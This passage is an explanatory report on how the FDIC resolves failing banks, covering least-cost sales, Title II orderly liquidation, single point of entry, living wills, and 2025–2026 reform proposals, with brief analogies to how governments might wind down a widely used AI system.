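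The least-cost test has a single measure, so officials can apply it quickly and defend the result, but it leaves out other things that matter. The FDIC sold First Republic to JPMorgan, already the country's largest bank. Critics said the sale reduced competition and made the "too big to fail" problem worse. Kress argues in *"Least-Cost" Resolution* that the FDIC had little choice, because the law required the cheapest option. Officials replacing a widely used AI system could face a similar problem if the only supplier able to take on its users were already the largest. They would also have no insurance fund whose losses they could use to compare the options.

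### Changes to bidding in 2025 and 2026

The FDIC has recently tried to get more and better bids at short notice. Hill reported in October 2025 that the agency had asked potential buyers what discouraged them from bidding. They wanted clearer rules, more flexible contracts and, above all, a complete and well-organized data room. Bidders who lack information about a bank lower their offers to allow for unexpected losses, and the insurance fund pays the difference.

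The FDIC caused some of the delay itself. Its old computer model for the least-cost test ran on outdated code and needed a lot of manual input, so staff often took days to process the bids. The new model cuts this to hours, which could determine whether a weekend sale is possible during a run.

On December 30, 2025, the FDIC published eleven sample documents so that bidders could study the paperwork before a bank failed. They included purchase and assumption agreements, a confidentiality agreement and financing terms, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC posts sample docs to provide clarity into marketing, sale process* (2025). Seven concerned loan sales. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Provides Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026), the FDIC had been reluctant to consider nonbanks' bids for a bank's loans before the closing unless they bid with a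 bank that would take the deposits. Its website now explained how it might offer the loans for sale to nonbanks in advance, and the sample documents included paperwork for an FDIC loan to help the buyer pay.

"Nonbanks" here means investors such as private equity firms, which have a lot of money but can't take deposits. Under a plan that Hill announced, the FDIC would vet them before a bank was for sale. A pilot was to start in January 2026 with firms that had taken part in earlier failed-bank sales and others that had shown interest in buying loans before a closing. The FDIC intended to publish the application process after getting their feedback. Checking bidders' finances in advance gives the FDIC one less task in the few days it might have during a run.

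In March 2026, the FDIC's board voted unanimously to withdraw a 2009 policy on private investors. The policy set conditions for these investors, although American Banker's *FDIC opens failed bank auctions to private equity firms* described it as a ban. According to an FDIC staff memo to the board, the conditions included special capital standards, a long minimum period of ownership, and tighter limits on dealings with affiliated companies. The staff worried that these discouraged investment.

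Private investors need a bank charter to take over a failed bank's deposits. Hill (2026) told Congress in June, in *Oversight of Prudential Regulators*, that the FDIC was working with the OCC and the Federal Reserve on a faster "shelf charter" for investors bidding on a bank that fails without warning. The FDIC had also begun testing whether large banks could fill a data room quickly and accurately.

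Looser standards for bidders should attract more of them and bring better prices, but could also put a failed bank in the hands of an owner who lets it fail again. Hill argues that finding no buyer, or only a very expensive one, may be worse than possible future trouble at the buyer, though he would still exclude firms with immediate weaknesses. His argument seems reasonable for a large bank with few possible buyers, but less persuasive for a small one that several healthy banks want to buy. American Banker also warns that sales of failed banks to large institutions could concentrate the industry, but letting nonbanks bid could reduce that danger by giving the largest banks more competition.

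Congress is also considering changes. In July 2026, the House passed a wide-ranging banking bill 270 to 155, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House passes Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026). The House Rules Committee's text includes sections titled "Least Cost Exception" and "Enhancing Bank Resolution Participation." The bill went to the Senate the next day, according to the U.S. Congress's record of the *Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026).

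United Fidelity was the largest bank to fail after the FDIC began these changes. Its buyer was conventional, a bank that had also bought Silicon Valley Bank after it failed in 2023.

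## How does Dodd-Frank's orderly liquidation work?

The FDIC's ordinary powers cover only the insured bank, and a large bank is usually one of many companies in a group. Its parent, or holding company, may also own a securities broker, foreign units, and a company that runs the computers for the whole group. If the group fails, a different law applies to each part. The FDIC takes the bank, the parent goes to bankruptcy court, the broker has its own liquidation procedure, and foreign officials deal with the foreign units. Those officials may keep any cash in their country, and the computers the bank uses may belong to a bankrupt sister company.

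When Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest American investment bank, collapsed in September 2008, the FDIC had no power over its parent company, which filed for bankruptcy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis*, a money market fund that had lent to Lehman took losses, and investors then withdrew $300 billion from other money market funds, a major source of short-term loans to businesses.

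Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act (sections 5381 to 5394 of Title 12) lets the FDIC become receiver of the company at the top of such a group. It covers American financial companies other than insured banks. A company that is not a bank's parent generally qualifies only if at least 85 percent of its revenue comes from financial activities, so an ordinary AI company would not qualify. Bankruptcy remains the first choice. Officials keep no list of companies that would go through Title II instead, and they decide whether to use it when a particular company is close to failing.

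### Three approvals and a day in court

The decision needs three approvals, which regulators call the "three keys." For a banking group, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend the receivership in writing. If the company is mainly a broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes instead of the FDIC. For an insurer, the director of the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office must agree. The recommendation must explain, among other things, why bankruptcy would not be appropriate.

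The Treasury Secretary holds the third key and must consult the President before using it. According to the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024), the Secretary has to make seven findings:

1. The company is in default or in danger of default. This includes a company that probably can't pay its debts as they fall due, or whose losses will probably use up nearly all its capital.
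2. Its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm the country's financial stability.
3. No private alternative, such as a buyer, can prevent the default.
4. The effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the benefit to financial stability.
5. The receivership would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account its cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging recklessness elsewhere.
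6. A regulator has ordered the company to convert any debt that it can require the company to turn into shares.
7. The company meets the legal definition of a financial company.

The Secretary then notifies the company. If its directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. If they refuse, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court holds a confidential hearing, where the company can object, and has 24 hours from receiving the petition to rule. If it doesn't, the petition succeeds "by operation of law," according to the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, and the FDIC can start work immediately.

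The court may review only the first and last of the seven findings, and can reject them only if they are "arbitrary and capricious." Roughly, this means a judge must approve the Secretary's decision if it had a rational basis, even if the judge would have decided differently. The company can't win by showing that its failure would be harmless or that a bankruptcy court could handle it, even though using Title II is justified only if neither is true.

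If the court sides with the company, it must immediately give the Secretary its reasons, and the Secretary can amend the petition and file it again. If the company loses, it has 30 days to appeal, but no court can suspend the receivership in the meantime, so the FDIC could replace the management and sell part of the business before the appeal is decided. Opponents have challenged this procedure as unconstitutional.

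Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition or the Secretary's decision faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Secrecy avoids the problem a charter hearing would have caused for TD Bank, where the news could have started a run. Title II gives a company slightly more protection beforehand than a bank has, since a bank gets no hearing before the Comptroller appoints a receiver. However, the company's lawyers would have very little time to prepare.

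### The bridge company

As receiver, the FDIC has much the same powers over the parent as it has over a failed bank. It can also charter a bridge financial company, a temporary new parent for the group, without going through the OCC. The FDIC transfers the old parent's assets to the bridge, including its ownership of the subsidiaries. The claims of the old parent's shareholders and most of its unsecured creditors stay in the receivership, and what they recover depends on how much the business turns out to be worth.

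As with a bridge bank, the FDIC replaces the directors and the executives responsible for the failure. It chooses the new board and chief executive from a list of people it has already vetted, and it can reclaim pay from senior executives who were substantially responsible. Most other employees keep their jobs, because the group needs people who know its customers and systems. The new managers run the business from day to day, but the FDIC must approve big decisions such as selling a subsidiary.

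The bridge can last at most five years, the same limit as for a bridge bank. The receivership itself ends after three years unless the FDIC's chair certifies to Congress that it needs a fourth. A fifth year also requires the Treasury Secretary's agreement. After that, the FDIC can extend the receivership only to finish lawsuits. The FDIC expects to need at least nine months to restructure a very large group, value it and settle the main claims.

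### Single point of entry

The FDIC plans to put only the parent company into receivership and keep the important subsidiaries open, a strategy called "single point of entry." The strategy requires the parent to have enough long-term debt to absorb the group's losses. Since 2017, the Federal Reserve has therefore required the eight U.S. banking groups that regulators consider globally important to issue a minimum amount of such debt. It also bars their parents from borrowing short-term from outsiders, so that few of the parent's creditors can demand their money back at short notice.

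Suppose a group has $1,000 billion in assets, and its subsidiaries owe depositors and other outsiders $800 billion. The parent has issued $120 billion in long-term bonds, and its shareholders' equity is $80 billion. The parent has put the combined $200 billion into the subsidiaries, $90 billion as share capital and $110 billion as loans.

The subsidiaries then lose $100 billion. They have $900 billion in assets but owe $910 billion, including the $110 billion to the parent, so they are insolvent. The parent is insolvent too, because its stake in them is now worth $100 billion and it owes its bondholders $120 billion.

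The FDIC puts the parent into receivership on a Friday evening and moves the subsidiaries to a bridge company. The bridge company forgives the $110 billion in loans. The subsidiaries now owe only the $800 billion due to outsiders, which leaves them with $100 billion in capital. They open on Monday, and their depositors lose nothing.

| Billions of dollars | Before the loss | After the loss | After the resolution |
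|---|---|---|---|
| Group's assets | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Subsidiaries' debts to outsiders | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Parent's bonds | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Equity | 80 | −20 | 100 |
| Owners | Old shareholders | Old shareholders | Former bondholders |

Months later, once accountants have valued the business, the bridge becomes an ordinary company. The FDIC gives the new company's shares to the bondholders in exchange for their claims. The bondholders receive a company worth $100 billion, about 83 percent of the $120 billion they were owed, and the old shareholders get nothing. The FDIC prefers this exchange because it doubts that any buyer, or the stock market, could absorb so large a company quickly.

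The bondholders may do better this way than in a breakup. If a rushed liquidation of every subsidiary raised only $780 billion, the outside creditors would lose $20 billion and the bondholders would lose everything. But the 83 percent comes from an appraisal, and the new shares could trade for less.

The arrangement can absorb losses of up to $200 billion before the subsidiaries' outside creditors are at risk. In practice the limit is lower, because each subsidiary needs some capital left over to satisfy its regulators and customers. If losses exceed that limit, the FDIC may have to put the bank or the broker through a separate procedure, and foreign authorities may seize the units in their countries. Single point of entry is meant to avoid this kind of breakup.

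### Why the law delays the end of derivatives contracts

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. An airline might have one that pays out when fuel prices rise. Large financial groups have enormous numbers of these contracts. Many of the contracts let the other party, called the counterparty, cancel as soon as the group fails and sell any collateral the group has given it.

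This right makes sense for each counterparty, but it is dangerous when they all use it at once. If 30 firms each hold $1 billion of the same mortgage bonds as collateral and sell them on the same morning, the price will probably fall sharply. Other owners of those bonds take losses, even if they never did business with the failed group. The group also loses contracts that protected it against changes in prices or interest rates, so its losses may grow.

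Bankruptcy normally stops creditors from seizing property, but Congress exempted derivatives to avoid disrupting financial markets. According to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e) of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform* (2025), the exemption instead helped spread the damage when Lehman failed, because counterparties could immediately terminate their contracts and sell the collateral.

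Under Title II, counterparties must wait until 5 p.m. Eastern time on the business day after the FDIC's appointment before they can cancel their contracts because of the failure. Payments under the contracts stop during the wait. If the FDIC moves a contract to the bridge company before the deadline, the counterparty can no longer cancel it because of the failure. The FDIC has until Monday if it is appointed on a Friday evening, but only until Wednesday if it is appointed on a Tuesday.

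Most of a large group's derivatives belong to its subsidiaries, but the parent often guarantees them. A contract may let the counterparty cancel if the guarantor fails, even when the subsidiary has paid everything it owes. Putting the parent into receivership could then set off cancellations throughout the group. Title II blocks these cancellations if the bridge takes over the guarantee by the same deadline, or if the FDIC otherwise gives the counterparty adequate protection. Because a foreign court might not apply Title II, U.S. regulators have also required the largest groups since 2017 to write these delays into the contracts themselves.

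Different rules apply to clearinghouses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. The FDIC must try to make every payment the failed company owes them. If it misses one, the U.S. Code lets the clearinghouse close out the company's trades immediately, because the clearinghouse has to make its own payments to others.

### Where the cash comes from

A financial group can have plenty of capital and still run out of cash, so Title II created the Orderly Liquidation Fund to lend to a company in receivership. The fund has no money of its own. The FDIC borrows from the Treasury when it needs to, after the Treasury Secretary has accepted its liquidation plan.

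For the first 30 days, the FDIC can borrow up to 10 percent of the total assets shown in the group's latest financial statements. After that, the limit is 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The FDIC can move to the higher limit sooner if it has finished valuing those assets, but it must also agree on a repayment schedule with the Treasury. The loan carries a surcharge to encourage the company to return to private lenders.

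The company's own assets are supposed to repay the loan. The government's claim ranks just after the receiver's expenses and ahead of all other unsecured claims. If the assets don't cover the debt, the FDIC must first recover money from creditors it paid more than their share of the liquidation, except for payments that kept essential operations going. It then charges financial companies with assets of $50 billion or more, with higher rates for larger and riskier ones. The Treasury should get its money back within five years, but the FDIC can extend the deadline with the Treasury Secretary's approval if collecting the money would endanger the financial system.

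### Does the plan leave room for bailouts?

The law professor Arthur Wilmarth argues in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* that the April 2024 plan leaves room for bailouts. He points out that canceling the parent's bonds improves the group's accounts but produces no new money to pay its bills. The FDIC would have to borrow that money from the Treasury, because lobbyists for the largest banks persuaded Congress not to make the banks pay into the fund in advance. Wilmarth expects officials to avoid such a loan because it would be politically awkward, and he thinks this is probably why they did not use Title II when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

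Suppose the invented group's depositors and lenders ask for $150 billion in the first week, and it has $40 billion on hand. It can't use the bondholders' $120 billion, because it spent that money long ago on loans and other assets. It needs another $110 billion, but the fund's initial limit is $100 billion. If no private lender will provide the other $10 billion, the FDIC must quickly finish its valuation and agree on a repayment schedule to qualify for the higher limit.

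The FDIC has a reasonable answer to concerns about cash. The largest groups already keep reserves for this situation, and the FDIC and the Federal Reserve have advised them to give the subsidiaries that provide essential services enough money to run for six months. A group should also find it easier to borrow once it is free of its parent's debts. The FDIC can guarantee private loans instead of lending directly, though those guarantees count toward the fund's limit at their expected cost. The FDIC also argues that propping up a failing company would be worse, since the government may end up protecting the shareholders and bondholders too.

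The plan therefore depends on private lenders returning within days. They might if they believed the valuation, but in a general panic they would have little time to check it and good reason to keep their cash.

The FDIC and its critics disagree partly about what counts as a bailout. The FDIC says taxpayers will bear no losses, and the law supports this by making other financial companies cover any shortfall. Critics also object to public loans that let some creditors escape losses. Under single point of entry, the subsidiaries' creditors should be paid in full, so they have less reason to care how much risk the group takes. The parent's bondholders do have a reason, but many of them may be ordinary savers with money in investment funds. American Banker's *Single point of entry plan ensures more megabank bailouts* warns that ordinary investors would bear most of the losses.

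The same article argues that the strategy breaks the law. Title II requires the receiver to "liquidate, and wind-up" the failed company's affairs, but under this strategy a similar giant company could emerge with new owners. The FDIC can reply that the law explicitly allows it to liquidate a company by moving its assets to a bridge company. The old parent does end, and the FDIC intends to sell or close enough of the business to make its successor smaller and easier to resolve. How much smaller would depend on decisions the FDIC made during the receivership, when it would also be trying to preserve the business's value for creditors.

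### An untested power

Regulators had never used Title II, according to the FDIC's April 2024 report, and Zhang still described it as untested in June 2026. According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the FDIC when it published the plan, acknowledged that people would doubt it until the agency had successfully resolved one of the largest American banking groups. Virág Blazsek goes further in *Regulators' rhetoric about bank failures doesn't match their actions*, calling such procedures politically unworkable and citing the bank bailouts of 2016, 2017 and 2023 in Europe and the United States.

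The House of Representatives voted in June 2017 to repeal Title II, but the title remained law. The 24-hour court procedure was still in force in September 2026, according to *§5382 Judicial Review*, PolicyRisk's online copy of the statute.

Zhang wants Congress to extend the procedure to somewhat smaller companies. He argues that regulators are unlikely to try it for the first time on a giant company during a panic, because a mistake could eliminate millions of jobs. They could practice on companies whose failure would be disruptive but bearable, much as the FDIC has become good at closing banks by closing thousands. He also thinks that a procedure for one company at a time can't calm a panic about the whole system, and more practice would not solve that problem. His argument for starting small seems just as strong for AI. If a government reserved its shutdown procedure for the most widely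 used system, officials would have to use it for the first time where a mistake would do the most harm.

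## What is in a living will, and what is it for?

Bankruptcy is still the preferred legal route for a failing financial group, but planning for it has to start well before the group runs out of cash. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act therefore requires large banking groups to periodically submit a plan for their "rapid and orderly resolution". The FDIC separately requires a plan from large insured banks. People call both plans living wills, although they cover different failures under different laws.

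### One plan for the group, another for the bank

| | Group plan | Insured-bank plan |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the requirement | Section 165(d) of Dodd-Frank | An FDIC rule |
| What it covers | The whole group | The insured bank |
| Procedure it assumes | Bankruptcy | FDIC receivership |
| Main concern | Damage to the financial system | The practical work of selling or running the bank |
| Who reviews it | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC | The FDIC |

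The difference in procedure affects who should write the plan. In a bankruptcy, a company's own managers prepare the filing and propose a plan to the court, so it makes sense for them to think it through beforehand. In a receivership, the FDIC makes those decisions. Comptroller of the Currency Gould (2026), who drafted both kinds of plan earlier in his career, considers it odd to ask a bank how the FDIC should act as its receiver.

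The largest groups have to write both. Many expect to use a bankruptcy version of single point of entry. Hill has asked whether such a group should spend time on a second plan for the failure of a bank that its first plan is meant to keep open. One reason to do so is that losses too big for the parent to absorb could still put the bank into receivership.

### What the group plan contains

Dodd-Frank itself mostly requires factual information. A group must describe its ownership, assets, debts and contracts, name its major counterparties, and have a way to find out who holds its collateral. It must also explain how it protects its insured bank from the risks taken by its other businesses.

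The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have added many expectations through guidance. The main one is that the eight largest American banking groups estimate how much capital and cash they would need to get through a failure. Cash is especially important because a company in bankruptcy can't borrow from the Orderly Liquidation Fund.

Suppose a group has $90 billion in cash and easily sold securities, and estimates that its subsidiaries would need $60 billion to keep operating while the parent is in bankruptcy. The parent has to file for bankruptcy before the reserve falls below $60 billion, or the subsidiaries may run out of money. The group therefore sets a trigger at, say, $70 billion, at which point the directors must meet and decide what to do. If the $60 billion estimate is too low, the parent files too late and its subsidiaries fail too, while an estimate that is too high may lead the directors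 to bankrupt a group that could have recovered.

Gould, who used to check these estimates for banks, thinks they depend too heavily on assumptions and are less rigorous than other financial models. But banking groups have built them into their internal rules, so the estimates could help determine when one of the largest groups in the world goes bankrupt.

The guidance also covers the group's legal structure. A large group may have hundreds of companies, and a business is hard to sell if its staff, contracts and computers are spread across five of them. The agencies expect groups to rationalize this structure and to keep doing so whenever they create or reorganize a company.

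Each plan has a public section, and the rest is confidential. In August 2025, the agencies released the public sections for the eight largest American groups and 56 foreign ones, and the FDIC released those of 12 insured banks, according to ICBA's *Agencies release resolution plans for large banks* (2025).

### What the insured-bank plan contains

The current rule, the FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (2024), applies to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Banks with $100 billion or more write a full plan, and smaller ones file a shorter package of information. A full plan is supposed to get insured depositors their money promptly, raise as much as possible from the bank's assets, limit creditors' losses, and deal with any danger to the wider economy.

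According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026), a full plan must include a strategy for resolving the bank, a scenario in which the bank gets into serious trouble, and a method for estimating what the bank would be worth. The bank must identify parts that the FDIC could sell separately, such as a regional branch network, and list its key employees and suggest how to keep them. It must also describe its deposits, derivatives, main computer systems, software licenses, and connections to payment networks.

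The bank must list its critical services, meaning those it can't operate without, such as data processing by a sister company. It must also identify anything it does that is important to a region, an industry or other financial firms. European law calls these critical functions, meaning activities whose sudden loss would harm people who can't quickly replace them. A receiver needs the list of services to keep the bank running, and the list of functions to know who would be hurt if the bank stopped.

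In April 2025, the FDIC waived some of these requirements. Banks no longer had to invent a failure scenario, value the whole bank, or base their strategy on a bridge bank. Dropping the bridge bank requirement reflected Hill's preference for a weekend sale.

### When a plan fails

If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly decide that a group's plan is not credible, the group must correct it. If it doesn't, the regulators can require it to hold more capital or cash, or limit its growth and activities. If it still has no acceptable plan two years after they impose these measures, they can order it to sell assets or businesses.

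The agencies used the milder sanction against Wells Fargo in December 2016. They barred it from setting up new foreign banking units or buying nonbank companies, and lifted the restrictions the following April after the bank improved its plan. Officials can use such a penalty on a large bank because the bank can survive it. The charter hearing that TD Bank avoided had no milder penalty as a first step.

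The FDIC can find an insured-bank plan not credible if the strategy is flawed, or if the bank has not backed up its information with data and capabilities that the FDIC can check. It can require the bank to resubmit a poor plan, but it has no power to break up the bank over one. A violation of the rule can lead to ordinary enforcement action.

Groups submitted the first plans in 2012, and Gould gives an unflattering account of how the agencies handled the process. The agencies asked for more information a few months before the 2013 plans were due and moved the deadline to October. They commented on those plans in August 2014, clarified the comments in February 2015, and told the groups to skip a year. The groups submitted new plans in July 2015. In April 2016, the agencies failed the plans of five of the eight largest American groups, based, Gould says, on expectations they had never published.

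The agencies issued guidance for the 2017 plans at the same time, but did not ask for public comment on largely the same guidance until 2018. Guidance isn't supposed to be binding, but the groups followed it because the agencies had told them to address it satisfactorily and had the power to break them up.

So many failures could mean that the plans were poor, that the agencies kept changing their requirements, or both. A bank can't reasonably prepare for requirements it hasn't seen. But the agencies had only a few years' experience of judging such plans, and were unlikely to have known from the start what to ask for.

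By 2024 the criticism had narrowed to derivatives. Regulators found weaknesses in how the 2023 plans of Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup dealt with them. The four banks had fixed these weaknesses by May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). The agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banking groups or the 56 foreign ones. On September 29 the agencies published letters to another 15 banking organizations about plans submitted in October 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026).

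A clean result doesn't prove that a group could fail safely. None of the eight has failed since it began writing plans, so nobody has compared their plans with an actual failure. The agencies also asked for less this time. According to Moore & Van Allen's *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar*, the agencies did not direct the eight groups to refine their capabilities in particular ways, and left them to examine their own weaknesses.

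Gould abstained from the FDIC board's vote on the May letters. He called the process "seriously flawed" and "extralegal," according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026).

### Is the planning worth it?

Supporters say that planning makes groups simpler and easier to take apart, even if nobody follows the plan. There is good evidence that planning changes groups, some of it from Gould, the best-placed critic, who says the agencies' expectations caused them to reorganize. He objects because he thinks guidance should not dictate a company's structure, and that a structure designed for failure can make a company less efficient at serving customers. It is harder to show that the reorganized groups would be easier to take apart, since none has had to be.

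Michael Hsu, then Acting Comptroller, gave another argument when he backed the FDIC's new rule in June 2024. He said that if regulators become complacent about whether banks can fail safely, they risk a disorderly failure, an emergency rescue, and a loss of public trust in both banks and regulators. This is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show whether a long document from the bank is the right way to do it.

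Gould thinks it usually isn't. He describes a "resolution planning industry" of departments at banks and regulators, outside consultants and lawyers, whose jobs depend on the exercise continuing, and says he was part of it. Several teams spend months or years on each plan, and the result is too long to be much use to a director or official in an emergency. He also points out that neither Silicon Valley Bank nor Credit Suisse followed its plan when it collapsed in 2023.

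The FDIC's rule explicitly leaves the agency free to ignore a bank's plan, so it breaks no promise by departing from one. A plan could still be useful if the receiver ignored its strategy and used only its list of computer systems. But if only the facts are useful, the FDIC could ask for those without requiring a strategy.

Gould also suspects that planning has made the FDIC worse at closing banks. He cites an estimate by Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, that the bank failures it handled over fifteen years cost at least $45 billion more than they should have, with $41 billion of that due to new inefficiencies in the resolution process. The timing doesn't fit this suspicion very well, because by Gould's own account the rise in costs began with the financial crisis, several years before any bank submitted a living will. Planning may have taken staff away from more useful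 work, but the estimate doesn't show that it did.

The FDIC's inspector general reported in December 2024 that the agency's readiness to resolve large regional banks was "not sufficiently mature." Gould uses this finding against the plans. But the inspector general also wanted the insured-bank plans improved, and traced their problems partly to a pause in the program from 2018 to 2021 and a shortage of staff to review them. The finding could therefore support improving the plans as easily as requiring fewer of them.

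Gould would keep the group plans, which the law requires, but ask for them only every five to ten years. He doubts that the FDIC has the legal authority to require plans from insured banks, because Congress never explicitly told it to.

Hill's position is more moderate. He wants banks to demonstrate what they can do rather than describe it, and he gives the list of key employees as an example. A list in a plan goes out of date as people leave, so it would be more useful for the FDIC to know that the bank can produce an accurate one on the day it fails. The same would be true of an AI company, whose models and staff may change several times between plans.

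### The June 2026 proposal

On June 25, 2026, the FDIC's board approved a proposal to rewrite the insured-bank rule in line with Hill's views. The proposal would cut more than half of the required content, according to the FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Amend the Rule Requiring Resolution Submissions* (2026). The number of banks required to file would fall from 48 to 32, according to KPMG's *Resolution submissions FDIC proposal* (2026).

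| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | $50 billion in assets or more | $100 billion or more, adjusted for inflation |
| Timing | Every two or three years, with updates between | Every three years, with notices of major changes |
| Strategy, failure scenario and valuation | Full plans only, partly waived in 2025 | Dropped |
| Effects of a failure on the economy | Required | Dropped |
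| Parts the FDIC could sell separately | Required | Dropped |
| Critical services | A list, with any that a failure might interrupt | A list, with contracts that let the supplier quit or change its terms |
| Computer systems | An inventory | A map of the bank's IT architecture as well |
| Daily cut-off times for processing deposits and loans | Not required | Required |
| Public section | Required | Dropped |
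| Approval by the bank's directors | Generally required | Dropped |
| FDIC's test | Whether the plan is credible | Whether the filing meets the rule's requirements |

The new items cover what a closing team would want to know when it shuts a bank on a Friday afternoon. Banks process payments in batches, and a transfer sent after the cut-off waits until the next business day. To determine exactly what was in each account when the bank failed, the FDIC must know when and how it can halt or redirect money. Banks would have to identify key employees who also work for a sister company, because the receiver might find it harder to keep them. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), several of these additions came out of the 2023 bank failures.

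The FDIC would drop the hypothetical analysis because it has to do that work itself when a bank is failing. This is a good reason to drop the bank's estimate of its own value, which would be out of date by then, but a weaker reason to drop the section on economic effects. A bank's importance to a region or industry changes slowly, and officials with a weekend to choose a buyer may have little time to work it out.

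Investors and researchers can now read, in the public section, at least an outline of what a large bank told the FDIC. The proposal would end that section, so they would have to trust that the filing exists and is adequate.

The FDIC would also give up its power under the rule to make banks demonstrate their capabilities. A companion proposal would instead offer them lower insurance premiums. A large bank's premium is roughly its assets minus its tangible equity, multiplied by a rate that depends on its risk. The FDIC would cut that rate by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points, for every large bank. Banks could earn a further cut of up to one basis point by proving they are prepared for failure.

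Half of this extra discount is for passing a test. The bank would have 48 hours to fill a virtual data room with everything a bidder needs, and it would get no credit for a partial answer. The other half is for giving the FDIC temporary access to its ledger, deposit and loan data, so that the agency can build systems to receive them quickly in a real failure. For a bank with $200 billion in assets after subtracting its equity, each half would be worth $10 million a year:

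$200 billion × 0.005% = $10 million

Paying banks to take the test is a clever way around the legal doubts, since the FDIC's power to set premiums is clear. But banks would get at least four weeks' notice and could do much of the work before the 48 hours began, whereas a bank facing a run might have only a day or two in all. Passing would show that a bank can assemble the information, which is useful, but not that it can do so without warning. The test would also be voluntary. A badly organized bank might decide $10 million was not worth the trouble, which would leave the FDIC knowing least about the banks that are hardest to sell.

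Data access also creates a security risk, and Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the FDIC did not discuss how it would protect the data from hackers. Gould (2026) raised a similar concern at the June board meeting, mentioning a data breach at the OCC. He voted for both proposals but called them first steps. He said he would also seek changes to the FDIC's structure and staffing so that its officials had less incentive to expand the planning again.

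Others worry that the FDIC is going too far. The 2024 rule, adopted under Martin Gruenberg, required banks to provide strategies that didn't depend on a weekend sale, according to American Banker's *FDIC resolution shift favors speed; critics warn of costs*. That requirement was useful because the FDIC may have to run a bank if no buyer appears, and under the proposal it would no longer have the bank's strategy for doing so.

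Comments on both proposals closed on August 31, 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. The FDIC has already partly suspended the old rule by exempting every bank from filing in 2027. The group plans have not changed yet, but Hill said in May that he expected to discuss parts of that process with the Federal Reserve.

### Who works out what is insured?

On October 30, 2026, the FDIC's board voted unanimously to propose ending another requirement, known as Part 370. The rule, which the FDIC adopted in 2016, requires banks with at least two million deposit accounts to maintain systems that can work out, within 24 hours of a failure, how much of each depositor's money is insured. It affects 31 banks, according to *The FDIC Is Taking Back a Job It Handed 31 Big Banks* (Gayed, 2026).

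The calculation is hard because the $250,000 limit applies to each category of ownership, not to each account. Suppose a woman has $200,000 in savings and a $100,000 certificate of deposit, both in her own name, and shares a $300,000 account with her husband. The FDIC adds the two accounts in her name together and insures $250,000 of their $300,000 total. It insures all of the joint account, which is in a different category where each spouse has a separate limit. A large bank has to sort millions of accounts this way before the FDIC can pay depositors or sell only the insured deposits.

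Under the proposal, the FDIC's own systems would do the calculation. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) describes this as a bet that the agency's technology has caught up. Hill had earlier proposed that banks still keep their deposit records in a standard format, according to Orrick's *FDIC's Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026). One good system at the FDIC would be cheaper than 31 at the banks, but it would also be a single point of failure. The FDIC would not know whether the system could handle a giant bank's records until it tried. The proposal is not final, and comments are open until January 4, 2027.

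### In Europe, the authority writes the plan

In the European Union, officials write a bank's resolution plan. They start from the bank's own recovery plan, which sets out how it would get out of trouble without failing, and add operational and financial data that the bank provides in a set format. The bank must also map the services its critical functions depend on and show how it could keep those services running during a resolution.

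Cleary Gottlieb describes the current American rule, under which banks write their own plans, as the inverse of the European approach, and the June proposal as a step toward that approach. A bank knows its own computers and contracts better than any official does, but its managers have little reason to dwell on their own failure, and they won't be in charge when it happens. An authority that writes the plan will have to carry it out, so it has good reason to make the plan realistic.

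The FDIC would adopt only part of the European approach, however. The proposal would relieve banks of writing a strategy but would not require the FDIC to write one for each bank instead. The agency would have more useful data and more freedom to decide what to do with it. It would also need enough skilled staff to do the analysis that banks had stopped doing, and it had already been short of staff to review the banks' analysis.

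## Were the plans followed when large banks failed in 2023?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) sent the FDIC its first living will in December 2022 and failed three months later. The officials who closed it made little use of the plan. Signature Bank of New York failed the same weekend, before its first plan was due. A week later, the Swiss government arranged a takeover of Credit Suisse, although the bank's supervisor had a plan for its failure and considered the plan ready. First Republic's failure in May was the only big one that spring that looked much like an ordinary FDIC closing.

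### Silicon Valley Bank's last three days

SVB served technology start-ups and the investors who funded them. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and by the end of 2022 it had about $209 billion in assets and $175 billion in deposits. It had invested much of this money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 88 percent of its deposits were uninsured when it failed, according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

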